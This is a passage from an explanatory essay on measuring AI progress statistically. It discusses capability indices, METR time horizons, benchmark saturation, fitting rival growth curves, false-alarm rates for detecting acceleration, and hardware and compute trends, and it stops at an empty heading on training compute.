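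The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of that scale. The predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or if we multiply every C and D by a constant and divide every α by it. On the scale Ho and colleagues chose, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, while two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet have 1.81 and 1.97. On the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is therefore 35 to 46 percent higher on the first scale but 15 percent higher on the second. Because the choice of scale is arbitrary, a percentage growth rate for the ECI is meaningless.

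One can measure progress in points gained per year. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a steeper slope means faster progress. Steady progress is therefore a straight line on an ordinary axis.

Exponential growth in a model's time horizon appears as a straight line in the ECI, which is easy to mistake for slow growth. Ho and colleagues estimate that the time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is the model's estimated capability. This equation accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that conversion stays constant, an upward bend in the ECI is equivalent to a shrinking doubling time for the time horizon.

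Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Anyone claiming an acceleration should record which version of the index they used.

### The case against any scale for capability

Lewis argues that both measures fail as scales of capability. A score indicates how well a model answers questions like those on the test, and that skill in turn indicates how good the model is at what people care about, such as mathematics. Even if both relationships are loose, scores can show which of two models is probably better, but they can show how much better only if both relationships are almost exact.

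METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the trend is exponential because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady improvement in models would show up as exponential growth in human hours.

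Lewis's main worry about the ECI is that the tests change along with the models. Developers design benchmarks to tell current and near-future systems apart, and the METR author says METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that new models had just been trained to do. METR's task set has a similar break between very short tasks and longer ones. Progress on both measures appears to speed up around 2024, and Lewis thinks the change of tests could have produced both accelerations. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the ECI's equation is supposed to allow for differences in slope.

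The replies to his essay mostly accept the problem but disagree about how serious it is. One commenter pointed out that temperature was also hard to measure, because thermometers based on different physical effects disagree except where their makers calibrate them to agree. Engineers manage by checking whether a measurement predicts an outcome they need. Another commenter said that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. A third objected that the ECI and the time horizon express the same progress in different units, which is also Lewis's view. The founder of a company that plans quarterly assessments of AI proposed asking a panel how close AI is to a defined threshold, but conceded that the definition of the threshold has the same weakness. The panel's answer would also be a number between 0 and 1, which cannot follow any of the growth curves considered here.

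Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure because people care about it directly. A commenter agreed that revenue is "a pretty nice number", but pointed out that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. A natural unit makes a growth rate meaningful, but that doesn't mean the trend will continue.

Lewis's argument invalidates unqualified claims that AI capability "is exponential". It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that progress on a fixed set of tasks changed pace at a particular time, because a smooth distortion of the scale cannot create a sudden change in slope. A change in the tests can create one, so researchers who find a sudden change in slope should repeat the analysis using only tests that work well both before and after it.

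### Which models to count

The next choice is which models to include. A chart of record-holders includes only models that beat every earlier model. A running top ten adds those that ranked among the ten best or ten largest when they came out. A chart of all notable models also includes small and specialised ones.

Suppose the training compute of the largest models grows fourfold a year and that of small models twofold. If companies release equal numbers of both every year, a line fitted to all of them rises about 2.8-fold a year. If small models then make up a growing share of releases, the line flattens further, though neither group has slowed. A chart of all notable models shows the industry's overall trend, but it can hide an acceleration among the largest models.

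A trend fitted to the top ten has the same slope as one fitted to the record-holders if the followers stay the same amount of time behind. The top-ten slope is steeper if the followers are catching up and shallower if they are falling back. The gap is small for capability. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress at the record-holders' pace of 0.55 units a year.

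Using only record-holders, as Ho and colleagues did for their trend, leaves few data points and favours models with lucky scores, even though record-holders seem the natural choice for detecting an explosion. If someone tests ten equally good models with normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and with fifty models about 2.25. A growing number of releases can therefore raise the record even if the models don't improve. The top ten models are less affected by this luck and provide more data points, so they make a useful check.

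Measurements are also missing for practical reasons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimates the trend without some older models that were far from the frontier when they came out. METR warns that its list of the most capable models is incomplete because it has limited staff and each measurement takes at least one to two weeks. Its public chart also covers only models that companies have released, so it would not show the start of an explosion inside a company.

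### Running out of hard enough tests

A benchmark with 1,000 questions can concentrate them at one level of difficulty or spread them out. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that the first design detects small differences over a narrow range, while the second covers a wide range but is noisy throughout. Both designs have a ceiling, where the best models get nearly everything right and further progress no longer shows. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years.

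A saturated test makes rapid progress look like an S-curve. With time horizons, the ceiling can have the opposite effect, because METR estimates the horizon from a fitted curve that is poorly constrained where there are few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range the best models passed through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours.

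METR later increased the number of tasks in the set from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even this larger set as nearly saturated. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how loosely the data fix the top of the scale. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours:

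- If it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen to 9 hours. The better record on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent sooner.
- Without the tasks that are publicly available, the horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent.
- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. The longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be ones whose length someone overestimated.

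A 30 percent cut is about half a doubling. That is small compared with the rise since 2019, but most of these corrections lower the newest points more than the older ones, so they could remove an upward bend that depends on the last few models. The margins of error are larger still. METR's original 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of three and a half doublings.

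The ECI has no maximum, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. But the newest benchmarks have few good scores, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests. An explosion would first appear at the top of the scale, where there is the least evidence.

The table gives rough ratings for the main indicators. "Delay" is the likely time between faster AI research and a visible change in the indicator.

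| Indicator | Unit | Length of record | Noise | Ceiling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors per square millimetre | About five decades | Low | Size of atoms | Years, because new processes need new equipment |
| Price-performance | Computations per second per dollar | Over a century, with rough early estimates | Medium; depends on the machines and prices chosen | Physical limits of computing | Years for new chip technology |
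| Training compute | FLOP | About a decade for the largest models | Medium; outsiders must often estimate it | None in the measure; money, chips and power limit growth | Months to years; may not respond to a software-only explosion |
| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | Since 2019 | High; often a factor of two either way | About 16 hours with current tasks | Weeks to months after a model's release |
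| ECI | Arbitrary points | Since 2023 | Medium; past scores can shift | None in the formula, but it needs ever harder benchmarks | Weeks to months after a model's release |
| AI revenue | Dollars per year | A few years | Medium; private companies disclose it unevenly | Size of the economy | Months to years, while customers adopt the technology |
| Economic output | Inflation-adjusted dollars per year | Decades of official data, centuries of rough estimates | Low in recent data apart from recessions, high in old estimates | Energy, materials and labour | Years; probably the last to respond |

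## Fitting rival curves and judging how much data is enough

After choosing an indicator, a scale and a list of models, a researcher tests for acceleration by comparing growth curves. The researcher first plots the data, then fits several curves by the same method, compares them using a measure that penalises flexible curves, and finally checks which one best predicts data not used in the fit. People who skipped steps have announced singularities that their data did not support.

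### Two plots before any fit

The first plot shows the logarithm of the indicator against the date. On an ordinary axis, every exponential seems to take off suddenly, and taking the logarithm removes this false impression. The plot also shows outliers, gaps and places where the indicator's scale may be uneven.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady progress in AI ability would look like a burst of acceleration in METR's time horizon as it passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

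The second plot shows the doubling time against the date. At any moment, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of the first plot. Curves that look alike on the first plot can look quite different here. An exponential gives a horizontal line, and an upward kink gives a single step down. In a double exponential, the doubling time falls by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero. In a hyperbola, it falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the asymptote. In an S-curve, it keeps lengthening.

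This plot magnifies noise, because each doubling time is calculated from the difference between two uncertain measurements. Suppose a quantity doubles twice in a year and each measurement has a standard error of half a doubling. The measured rise will typically lie between 1.3 and 2.7 doublings, so the estimated doubling time could easily be 4.4 or 9.3 months when the true value is six. The plot can suggest which curves to try, but choosing between them requires a formal fit.

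### The five curves

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) give formulas for the first four curves below, which they used to reject a constant exponential for six long hardware series. Here y is the indicator, t is the date, and the other letters are parameters that the fit estimates.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters | What the extra parameters mean |
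|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ln y = α + βt | 2 | None; β is the growth rate |
| Kink | ln y = α + βt, plus γ(t − τ) after date τ | 4 | The growth rate changes by γ at date τ |
| Double exponential | ln y = ζ + e^(η + θt) | 3 | θ is the rate at which the growth rate itself grows |
| Power family | ln y = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λ(α + βt)) | 3 | λ sets the shape; at λ = 0 the curve is an exponential |
| S-curve | ln y = ln L − ln(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | 3 | L is the ceiling; t₀ is the inflection point, where y reaches half of L |

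The power family is useful because it includes the exponential as a special case, so a single number can measure the departure from it. Differentiating the formula gives

rate of improvement = β × y^(1−λ)

This is the returns model from the theory of intelligence explosions, with p = 1 − λ. If λ is below zero, p is above 1 and the curve has a vertical asymptote at t = −(α + 1/λ)/β. For example, the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) has λ = −1, α = 0 and β = 0.1, so its asymptote is at year 10. If λ is above zero, growth is slower than exponential.

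If the confidence interval for λ lies wholly below zero, the researcher can reject an exponential in favour of something faster, but can't conclude that the trend has an asymptote. A kink or a double exponential would also produce a negative λ, so the researcher has to fit those curves as well. The researcher also has to fit an S-curve, because growth may already be slowing.

### Errors that come in runs

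Ordinary least squares assumes that each point's distance from the curve is independent of its neighbours'. This assumption fails for AI models because companies copy each other's methods, so a new technique can lift a whole year's models above the trend. When this happens at the end of a series, the run of high points looks just like an upward bend.

Nagy and colleagues allow for this by letting the errors at two dates t and t′ be correlated:

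covariance = σ² × e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

The parameter σ² is the variance of the errors, and ρ sets how long a deviation lasts. If ρ is one year, the errors of two models released three months apart have a correlation of 0.78, so the second model adds much less information than an independent one. Ignoring the correlation makes confidence intervals too narrow, so the analysis finds bends in the trend too often.

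Errors are also correlated within a single model's score. Nguyen and Fithian point out that similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together, and so do repeated runs of one AI system on one task. Rerunning the same tasks therefore improves the estimate less than the same number of independent runs would.

### Comparing the fits

A curve with more parameters almost always fits better, even if the extra parameters only describe noise. The BIC charges for them:

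BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the fitted curve, and the curve with the lowest BIC is preferred. With data on 15 models and independent, normally distributed errors, the power family has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 17 percent to be preferred to an exponential, and a kink has to reduce it by about 30 percent. A small difference in BIC is weak evidence for either curve, and Nagy and colleagues judged the differences between their superexponential curves too small to rank them.

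Testing for a kink requires an extra precaution when its date is chosen from the data, because trying every possible date in any noisy series will turn up one where two lines fit noticeably better than one. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) show how to correct for this search in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. They split the models at each release date that leaves at least three on each side, and fit a separate line to each group. They then calculate an F-statistic for each split, which compares the improvement in fit with the remaining scatter, and put the break where F is largest.

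To find out how large F could get by chance, Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no break, each made by adding resampled errors to a single straight trend. They tested two measures from the same experiments. The first, how much less computing power a model needs than a human expert to reach the same score, has a clear break in December 2025 (F = 26.5, p < 0.001), when its doubling time dropped from 14 months to 3. The second is how good the model's final result is compared with the expert's, regardless of computing power. Its largest F was 7.2. Chance would produce an F that large 12 percent of the time, so they kept a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

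The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data and searched again, the break fell on the original date in only 48 percent of draws and mostly at a nearby release in the rest. Letting the date vary widens the 95 percent interval for the new doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months. This kind of resampling usually treats errors as independent, so the p-value could still be too small if several successive models share a technique.

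Cross-validation penalises needless flexibility more directly. The researcher hides part of the data, fits each curve to the rest, and scores its predictions for the hidden part. Nguyen and Fithian did this with METR's task results, hiding a fifth at a time. METR's original method estimates how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, separately for each AI system. A simpler version with one steepness for all systems predicted the hidden results better on 11 of 12 measures, which suggests some of the estimated differences in steepness were noise.

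When testing a growth trend, it's better to hide the latest points than random ones. The researcher can fit the data up to 2023 and predict 2024, then fit up to 2024 and predict 2025, and so on. Hiding random points mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the middle of the record, where all five curves nearly agree.

The bootstrap refits a curve to many resampled versions of the data, which shows how much the curve's parameters depend on a few points. *Think Fast* (2026) used it on time horizons for tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. An exponential explained 87 percent of the variation and a hyperbola 82 percent, too small a difference to settle which shape is right. But the exponential changed little between resamples, while the date of the hyperbola's asymptote was highly sensitive to noise. A hyperbola may still be the right shape in such a case, but its date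 is too unreliable to quote.

### Why the final test needs new data

All of these comparisons rely on past data, and Nagy and colleagues warn that fits to past data are unreliable guides to the future, even after a penalty for extra parameters. Early data from an S-curve, for example, contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate, k, but almost none about the ceiling, L. In the logistic curve, the growth rate is k × (1 − y/L), so when y is 5 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 5 percent slower than it would be with no ceiling.

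*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not locate the ceiling. The paper also finds that S-curves fitted to ordinary noisy data tend to place the inflection point close to the present. In its simulated epidemic, later forecasts kept giving later inflection points until the real one arrived. For decades, forecasters have likewise predicted that world oil production would soon peak.

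This bias is a reason to be cautious about the S-curve that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models. The curve's inflection falls on 6 June 2025, less than six months before the newest model in the data. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they minimised errors in the horizons, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. They offer the curve as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast.

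Later data still allow a rough check of whether the inflection came in June 2025. After its inflection, a logistic curve is above half its ceiling, so it can never double again. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is almost 2.5 times its estimate for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but the rise is evidence against the June date.

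### A hyperbola and an exponential fitted by different rules

In 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed that a hyperbola fits METR's data better than an exponential. The author used the formula

H = C/(t_s − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, t_s the date of the asymptote, and q a number that sets how abruptly the curve rises. The simplest version, q = 1, had a third of the exponential's mean squared error and put the asymptote on 6 November 2025. With q = 3 it came about a year later.

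Another user found the mistake in the author's published code. The program fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. A fit to logarithms gives missing a two-minute horizon by half the same weight as missing a two-hour horizon by half, whereas errors on the few longest horizons dominate a fit to the horizons themselves. The exponential had therefore lost a comparison in which only the hyperbola had been fitted to the values used for scoring.

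The critic refitted both curves to the horizons and got a total error of 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2, though a fuller reply gives the hyperbola's error as 0.209. When the critic fitted both curves to the logarithms of the horizons, the hyperbola had an error of about 6.9, compared with 1.3 for the exponential. The author confirmed the mistake and put a correction at the top of the post.

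In the original results, the hyperbola's error had kept falling as q increased, until q reached 40. In the power family q equals −1/λ, so q = 1 means λ = −1, and q = 40 means λ = −0.025, which is almost an exponential. The fit therefore improved as the hyperbola came closer to an exponential. The author had kept q at 3 or below, partly by analogy with physics and partly by assuming that AI would manage tasks of any length soon after it managed month-long ones, and these assumptions produced the early dates.

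The correction did not show that growth will stay exponential. The critic also fitted a double exponential, which looked almost identical to the exponential over the period and had a very similar error, but predicts much faster growth from now on. An S-curve had a lower error, though with an extra parameter, and predicts much slower growth.

### The singularity on a Tuesday

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Cam Pedersen, 2026) half-jokingly fits hyperbolas to five series and ends with a countdown to a date in 2034. The series are scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), the number of tokens (units of text) a dollar buys from a language model, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI.

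Only the count of papers curved towards an asymptote. For the other four series, the fit kept improving as the asymptote moved further into the future, so a straight line fitted at least as well. When Pedersen searched for the single date that best fitted all five series, the result was always the latest date in the search range. The published date therefore depends entirely on the count of papers. A reader later found errors in three of the MMLU scores, and correcting them did not change the date by even a millisecond. The Copilot series has two points, and a hyperbola with two free parameters fits any two points exactly.

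Pedersen admits all this and concludes that human excitement is accelerating while the machines improve steadily. Even the single positive result is weaker than it looks, because the essay never compares the hyperbola with an exponential. An exponential also curves upward on a linear axis, so some hyperbola with an asymptote at a finite date will fit it better than a straight line does. A count of papers growing at a constant 50 percent a year could therefore have passed the test.

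The finding that the machines improve steadily is no better supported. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they cannot approach infinity. Pedersen also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. Plotting each series on a logarithmic axis would have shown both problems at the start.

### How many doublings are enough

In the earlier series, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, which is singular growth with λ of about −0.15. The first four doublings take 3.44 times as long as the first. In that time, an exponential that kept the first doubling time would have grown 2^3.44 = 10.8-fold, while the accelerating series has grown 16-fold, about 1.5 times as much. After eight doublings, the series is about five times as high as the exponential.

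METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a 95 percent interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, roughly a factor of two either way. That range is too wide to reveal a 1.5-fold difference, but a fivefold difference would be clear.

In practice the test is harder because nobody knows the starting rate. The researcher fits an exponential to the whole series, so the fitted line is steeper than the starting trend and accounts for much of the acceleration. The table shows the bend that remains after this fit, assuming one measurement at the start and one at each doubling. The last column compares that bend with the noise, assuming every measurement has an independent error as large as the Opus 4.5 interval implies. Statistical significance usually requires a bend of at least about two standard errors.

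| Doublings observed | Series compared with an exponential at the starting rate | Largest gap between the series and the best-fitting exponential | Expected size of the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 times | 8 percent | 0.4 standard errors |
| 8 | 4.9 times | 42 percent | 1.7 standard errors |
| 12 | 28 times | 2.3 times | 4.3 standard errors |

Eight doublings therefore fall just short, while twelve are comfortably enough. Measuring more models at each doubling helps, but slowly. After four doublings, it would take about 30 independent measurements per doubling, instead of one, to raise the bend to two standard errors. Extra models do not reduce an error they all share, such as overestimated lengths for METR's longest tasks.

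A high R², the share of variation that a curve explains, does not rule out faster-than-exponential growth. METR's exponential has an R² of 0.98, which Ge and colleagues say METR interprets as strong evidence for exponential growth. But an exponential fitted to the accelerating series above, with eight doublings and no noise, has an R² of 0.986. A straight line on a logarithmic plot will have a high R² for almost any steadily rising series that covers several doublings. Acceleration shows up in the pattern of the errors, which in the accelerating series are positive at both ends and negative in the middle.

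### A simulated alarm

Researchers can measure how often a test is wrong by running it on simulated data, where they know the right answer. Ho and colleagues did this for the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a typical run, they simulated 600 models released between 2020 and 2030, with capability rising steadily by release date until 2027 and twice as fast afterwards. They also simulated 30 benchmarks that got harder at a constant pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0 or 100 percent.

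They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one kink to the frontier models, using the program to find the date of the kink. They counted an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the kink to the slope before it exceeded a set threshold.

With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months when all models sped up, but detection took longer when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

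The simulated data are also better than most real data. In Ho and colleagues' example, the random error in capability has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, which by their conversion is about a 20 percent error in a time horizon. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 implies an error about twice as large on the same scale, and METR has measured far fewer models a year than the 60 in the simulation.

The method's greatest weakness is false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress with no acceleration, the method still detected an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average, and in 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. A summary on Epoch AI's website says the method can "reliably detect" a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but the summary doesn't mention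 the false alarms. It does mention that the simulation covers only sudden accelerations, while a real one might be gradual.

A false-alarm rate that high makes a single alarm weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that progress has really doubled in pace, and that the method catches 90 percent of real doublings. In 1,000 tests, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm reflected a real acceleration would be about 21 percent. At the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations, that chance would still be only 42 percent.

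On the real scores, the method placed a change in slope at April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for an alarm.

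## Testing hardware and training compute

Hardware and training compute provide the clearest tests of faster-than-exponential growth. Both have natural units, hardware records go back more than a century, and researchers have fitted competing growth curves to each.

### Six records that bend upward

Nagy and colleagues tested six series from a database that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Three measure performance: how much information fits into a given volume, how fast a cable carries it, and how many calculations a machine does per second. The other three take cost into account. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, and the calculation data from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-holders of each period.

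Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to each series on a logarithmic axis. Nagy and colleagues fitted the power family instead. Its shape parameter, λ, was statistically significantly below zero in all six series, so they rejected the exponential in favour of a hyperbola. The further λ is below zero, the faster the doubling time falls. If λ were −0.1, the doubling time would get about 25 days shorter every year.

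They then fitted a double exponential and a kink, whose date they estimated from the data. The kink also fitted better than the exponential in all six series. By BIC, it scored better than the hyperbola in every series except bandwidth, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. But the differences were small, and the estimated singularity dates were far too uncertain to use. The data therefore show that growth rates rose, but not which curve they followed.

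Nagy and colleagues did not trust the kinked model for forecasting either. A trend that has changed once can change again, and a model with two segments cannot predict a third. They quote the investor Steve Jurvetson, who warned that people can tell any story by choosing where the segments begin and end.

### Steady acceleration or a single break

Ray Kurzweil proposed the double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Some of the equations he later published also have solutions that reach infinity at a finite date, but he rejected those solutions. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he says the computing power a dollar buys took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle, and less than one year by the time he was speaking. Kurzweil (2006) gives a doubling time of one year.

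If the doubling time fell smoothly from three years in 1900 to one year in 2000, the growth rate tripled in a century. Extending that curve gives a predicted doubling time of about nine months in 2025.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found a single large break instead. Nordhaus collected price and performance figures for 253 devices and defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Just before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as that person. By 2006, a calculation cost about a seven-trillionth of what it had cost in 1850, after adjusting for inflation.

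Almost all of that fall came after the break. Nordhaus's best estimate for the break is 1944, though nearby years fit nearly as well. Before 1945 the cost fell by 0.6 percent a year, a rate he could not distinguish from zero. In the following decade it fell by 45 percent a year on a logarithmic scale, so it halved every year and a half.

Progress did not speed up steadily after that. Nordhaus's rates imply that the halving time lengthened to 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985, dropped to 11 months in the next decade, and rose to about 14 months from 1995 to 2006. He could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. A double exponential captures the long-run direction of these changes but not the four decades in which progress slowed.

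The break also coincides with a change in how Nordhaus measured machines. He mostly used addition speed until about 1944 and broader performance tests afterwards. The new tests probably did not create the break, though, because addition speed, which he could follow from 1900 to 1978, improved at almost the same rate as his full index. He warns that the figures before 1945 may contain large errors, but even a tenfold error would be small compared with the improvement that followed.

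### How successive technologies can mimic an explosion

The 1940s break came before anyone could use an electronic computer to design a better one, so feedback from AI cannot explain it. A succession of ordinary technologies can produce the same curve.

Suppose that each technology improves 16-fold before engineers exhaust it. The first doubles its performance every eight years, the second every four and the third every two. They last 32, 16 and 8 years. On a logarithmic plot they form three straight segments, each twice as steep as the last. A single hyperbola passes exactly through every corner:

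performance = (64/(64 − t))⁴

Fitting the power family to those corners gives λ = −0.25 and an asymptote at year 64. But in the example, no machine helps improve the next. The asymptote depends entirely on a fourth technology arriving at year 56 and improving twice as fast as the third, followed by a fifth that improves faster still.

Kurzweil counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to give computing exponential growth. Vacuum tubes were an earlier one, and engineers kept shrinking them until they could make them no smaller. Nordhaus lists seven stages of computing, starting with calculation by hand.

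Later technologies may improve faster because more people work on them. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers had built only 53 calculating machines by 1800. They built about 370 in the 1870s and 780,000 in the 1910s. An industry of that size can pay for far more research than a few inventors can. Kurzweil makes the same point in the *Edge* piece, describing a feedback loop in which people put more resources into computing as it gets cheaper. Those resources are money and engineers, so the loop doesn't require AI.

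Nagy and colleagues describe another way a hyperbola can arise, without feedback. They assume that an innovation has many requirements and arrives only when the last of them is ready. They also assume that its cost is −ln F(t), where F(t) is the probability that all the requirements are ready by date t. Performance is the inverse of cost.

Suppose there are n requirements, and each is equally likely to be ready at any moment within the next ten years. The probability that all are ready by year t is (t/10)ⁿ, so the cost is n × ln(10/t). As t approaches 10, the cost is close to n × (10 − t)/10, and performance is close to 10/[n × (10 − t)]. This is the standard hyperbola again, and it arises because the model assumes a last possible date for each requirement. Without that date, the same model could give exponential or slower growth. The assumption about cost is abstract, so the model is not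 a tested explanation of progress in computing, but it does show that a hyperbolic trend can arise without a feedback loop.

### Chips since 2011

All the curves that Nagy and colleagues preferred to the exponential imply higher growth rates in later years. The evidence since 2011 mostly contradicts this for calculation and its cost.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching scores on standard tests to the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most computers. Its rates imply that the cost of a computation halved every 1.5 years in 2000–2005, every 3.4 years in 2005–2015, and only about every 21 years in 2015–2022. The last figure averages four tests and depends heavily on one of them, in which computation became more expensive. Without that test, the halving time is nearly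 eight years, which is still a marked slowdown.

Heat is one reason. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power use. After that, faster chips would have overheated, so clock speeds stalled and manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. Coyle and Hampton also suggest that demand from applications such as AI may have raised the price of chips good at the type of arithmetic in the outlying test.

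AI mostly runs on other chips, especially graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Coyle and Hampton find a slowdown for GPUs too. The cost of a GPU computation halved about every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022.

More recent figures for AI chips look better. Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year (with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years.

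This does not mean that progress has sped up since Coyle and Hampton's data ended, because they counted one standard type of operation, while Epoch AI uses each chip's peak performance across number formats, which includes gains from circuits designed for AI. On its own measure, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in roughly nine years, or one every 1.7 years, so the long-run pace matches the recent pace on this measure.

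The quarterly figures also show that a short record can easily mislead. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. An analyst who started the series in mid-2024 could have reported a sharp acceleration that came from a single product cycle.

None of these results matches the nine-month doubling time that Kurzweil's curve implies for 2025. Even the fastest rate in Epoch AI's interval gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. Defenders of the curve can reply that recent data cover a single maturing technology and that a new one will restore the trend, as has happened before. They may be right, and a decade below the curve does not refute a century-long pattern. But if a slow decade can always be explained this way, the curve is of little use for detecting an acceleration now.

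Growth in transistor density has not sped up either. Gordon Moore, who gave Moore's law its name, originally said that density doubled every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Coyle and Hampton cite four publications from 2017 to 2020 for the view that physical limits are slowing this growth further.

The performance of individual AI chips has grown 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years, according to Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman (2024) estimates that leading chips' computation per unit of energy has grown slightly faster, at 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. This estimate predates the Blackwell chips.

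### The largest AI clusters

The size of the largest AI data centres is the one hardware series that may have accelerated. Size is usually measured in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest site had about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 and about 760,000 by late May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the record doubled every seven months, compared with the nine months it had previously found for leading AI supercomputers.

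The change from nine months to seven is weak evidence. A data centre can contain more than one supercomputer, so the two estimates measure different things. The newer series also covers only about three doublings and nine record-setting dates.

By November 2026 the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, the doubling time will have lengthened from seven months to about 11. Keeping to the seven-month trend would require a site with six million. Companies may still announce or finish a larger site, but the known plans show no further acceleration.

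### Rival curves for training compute

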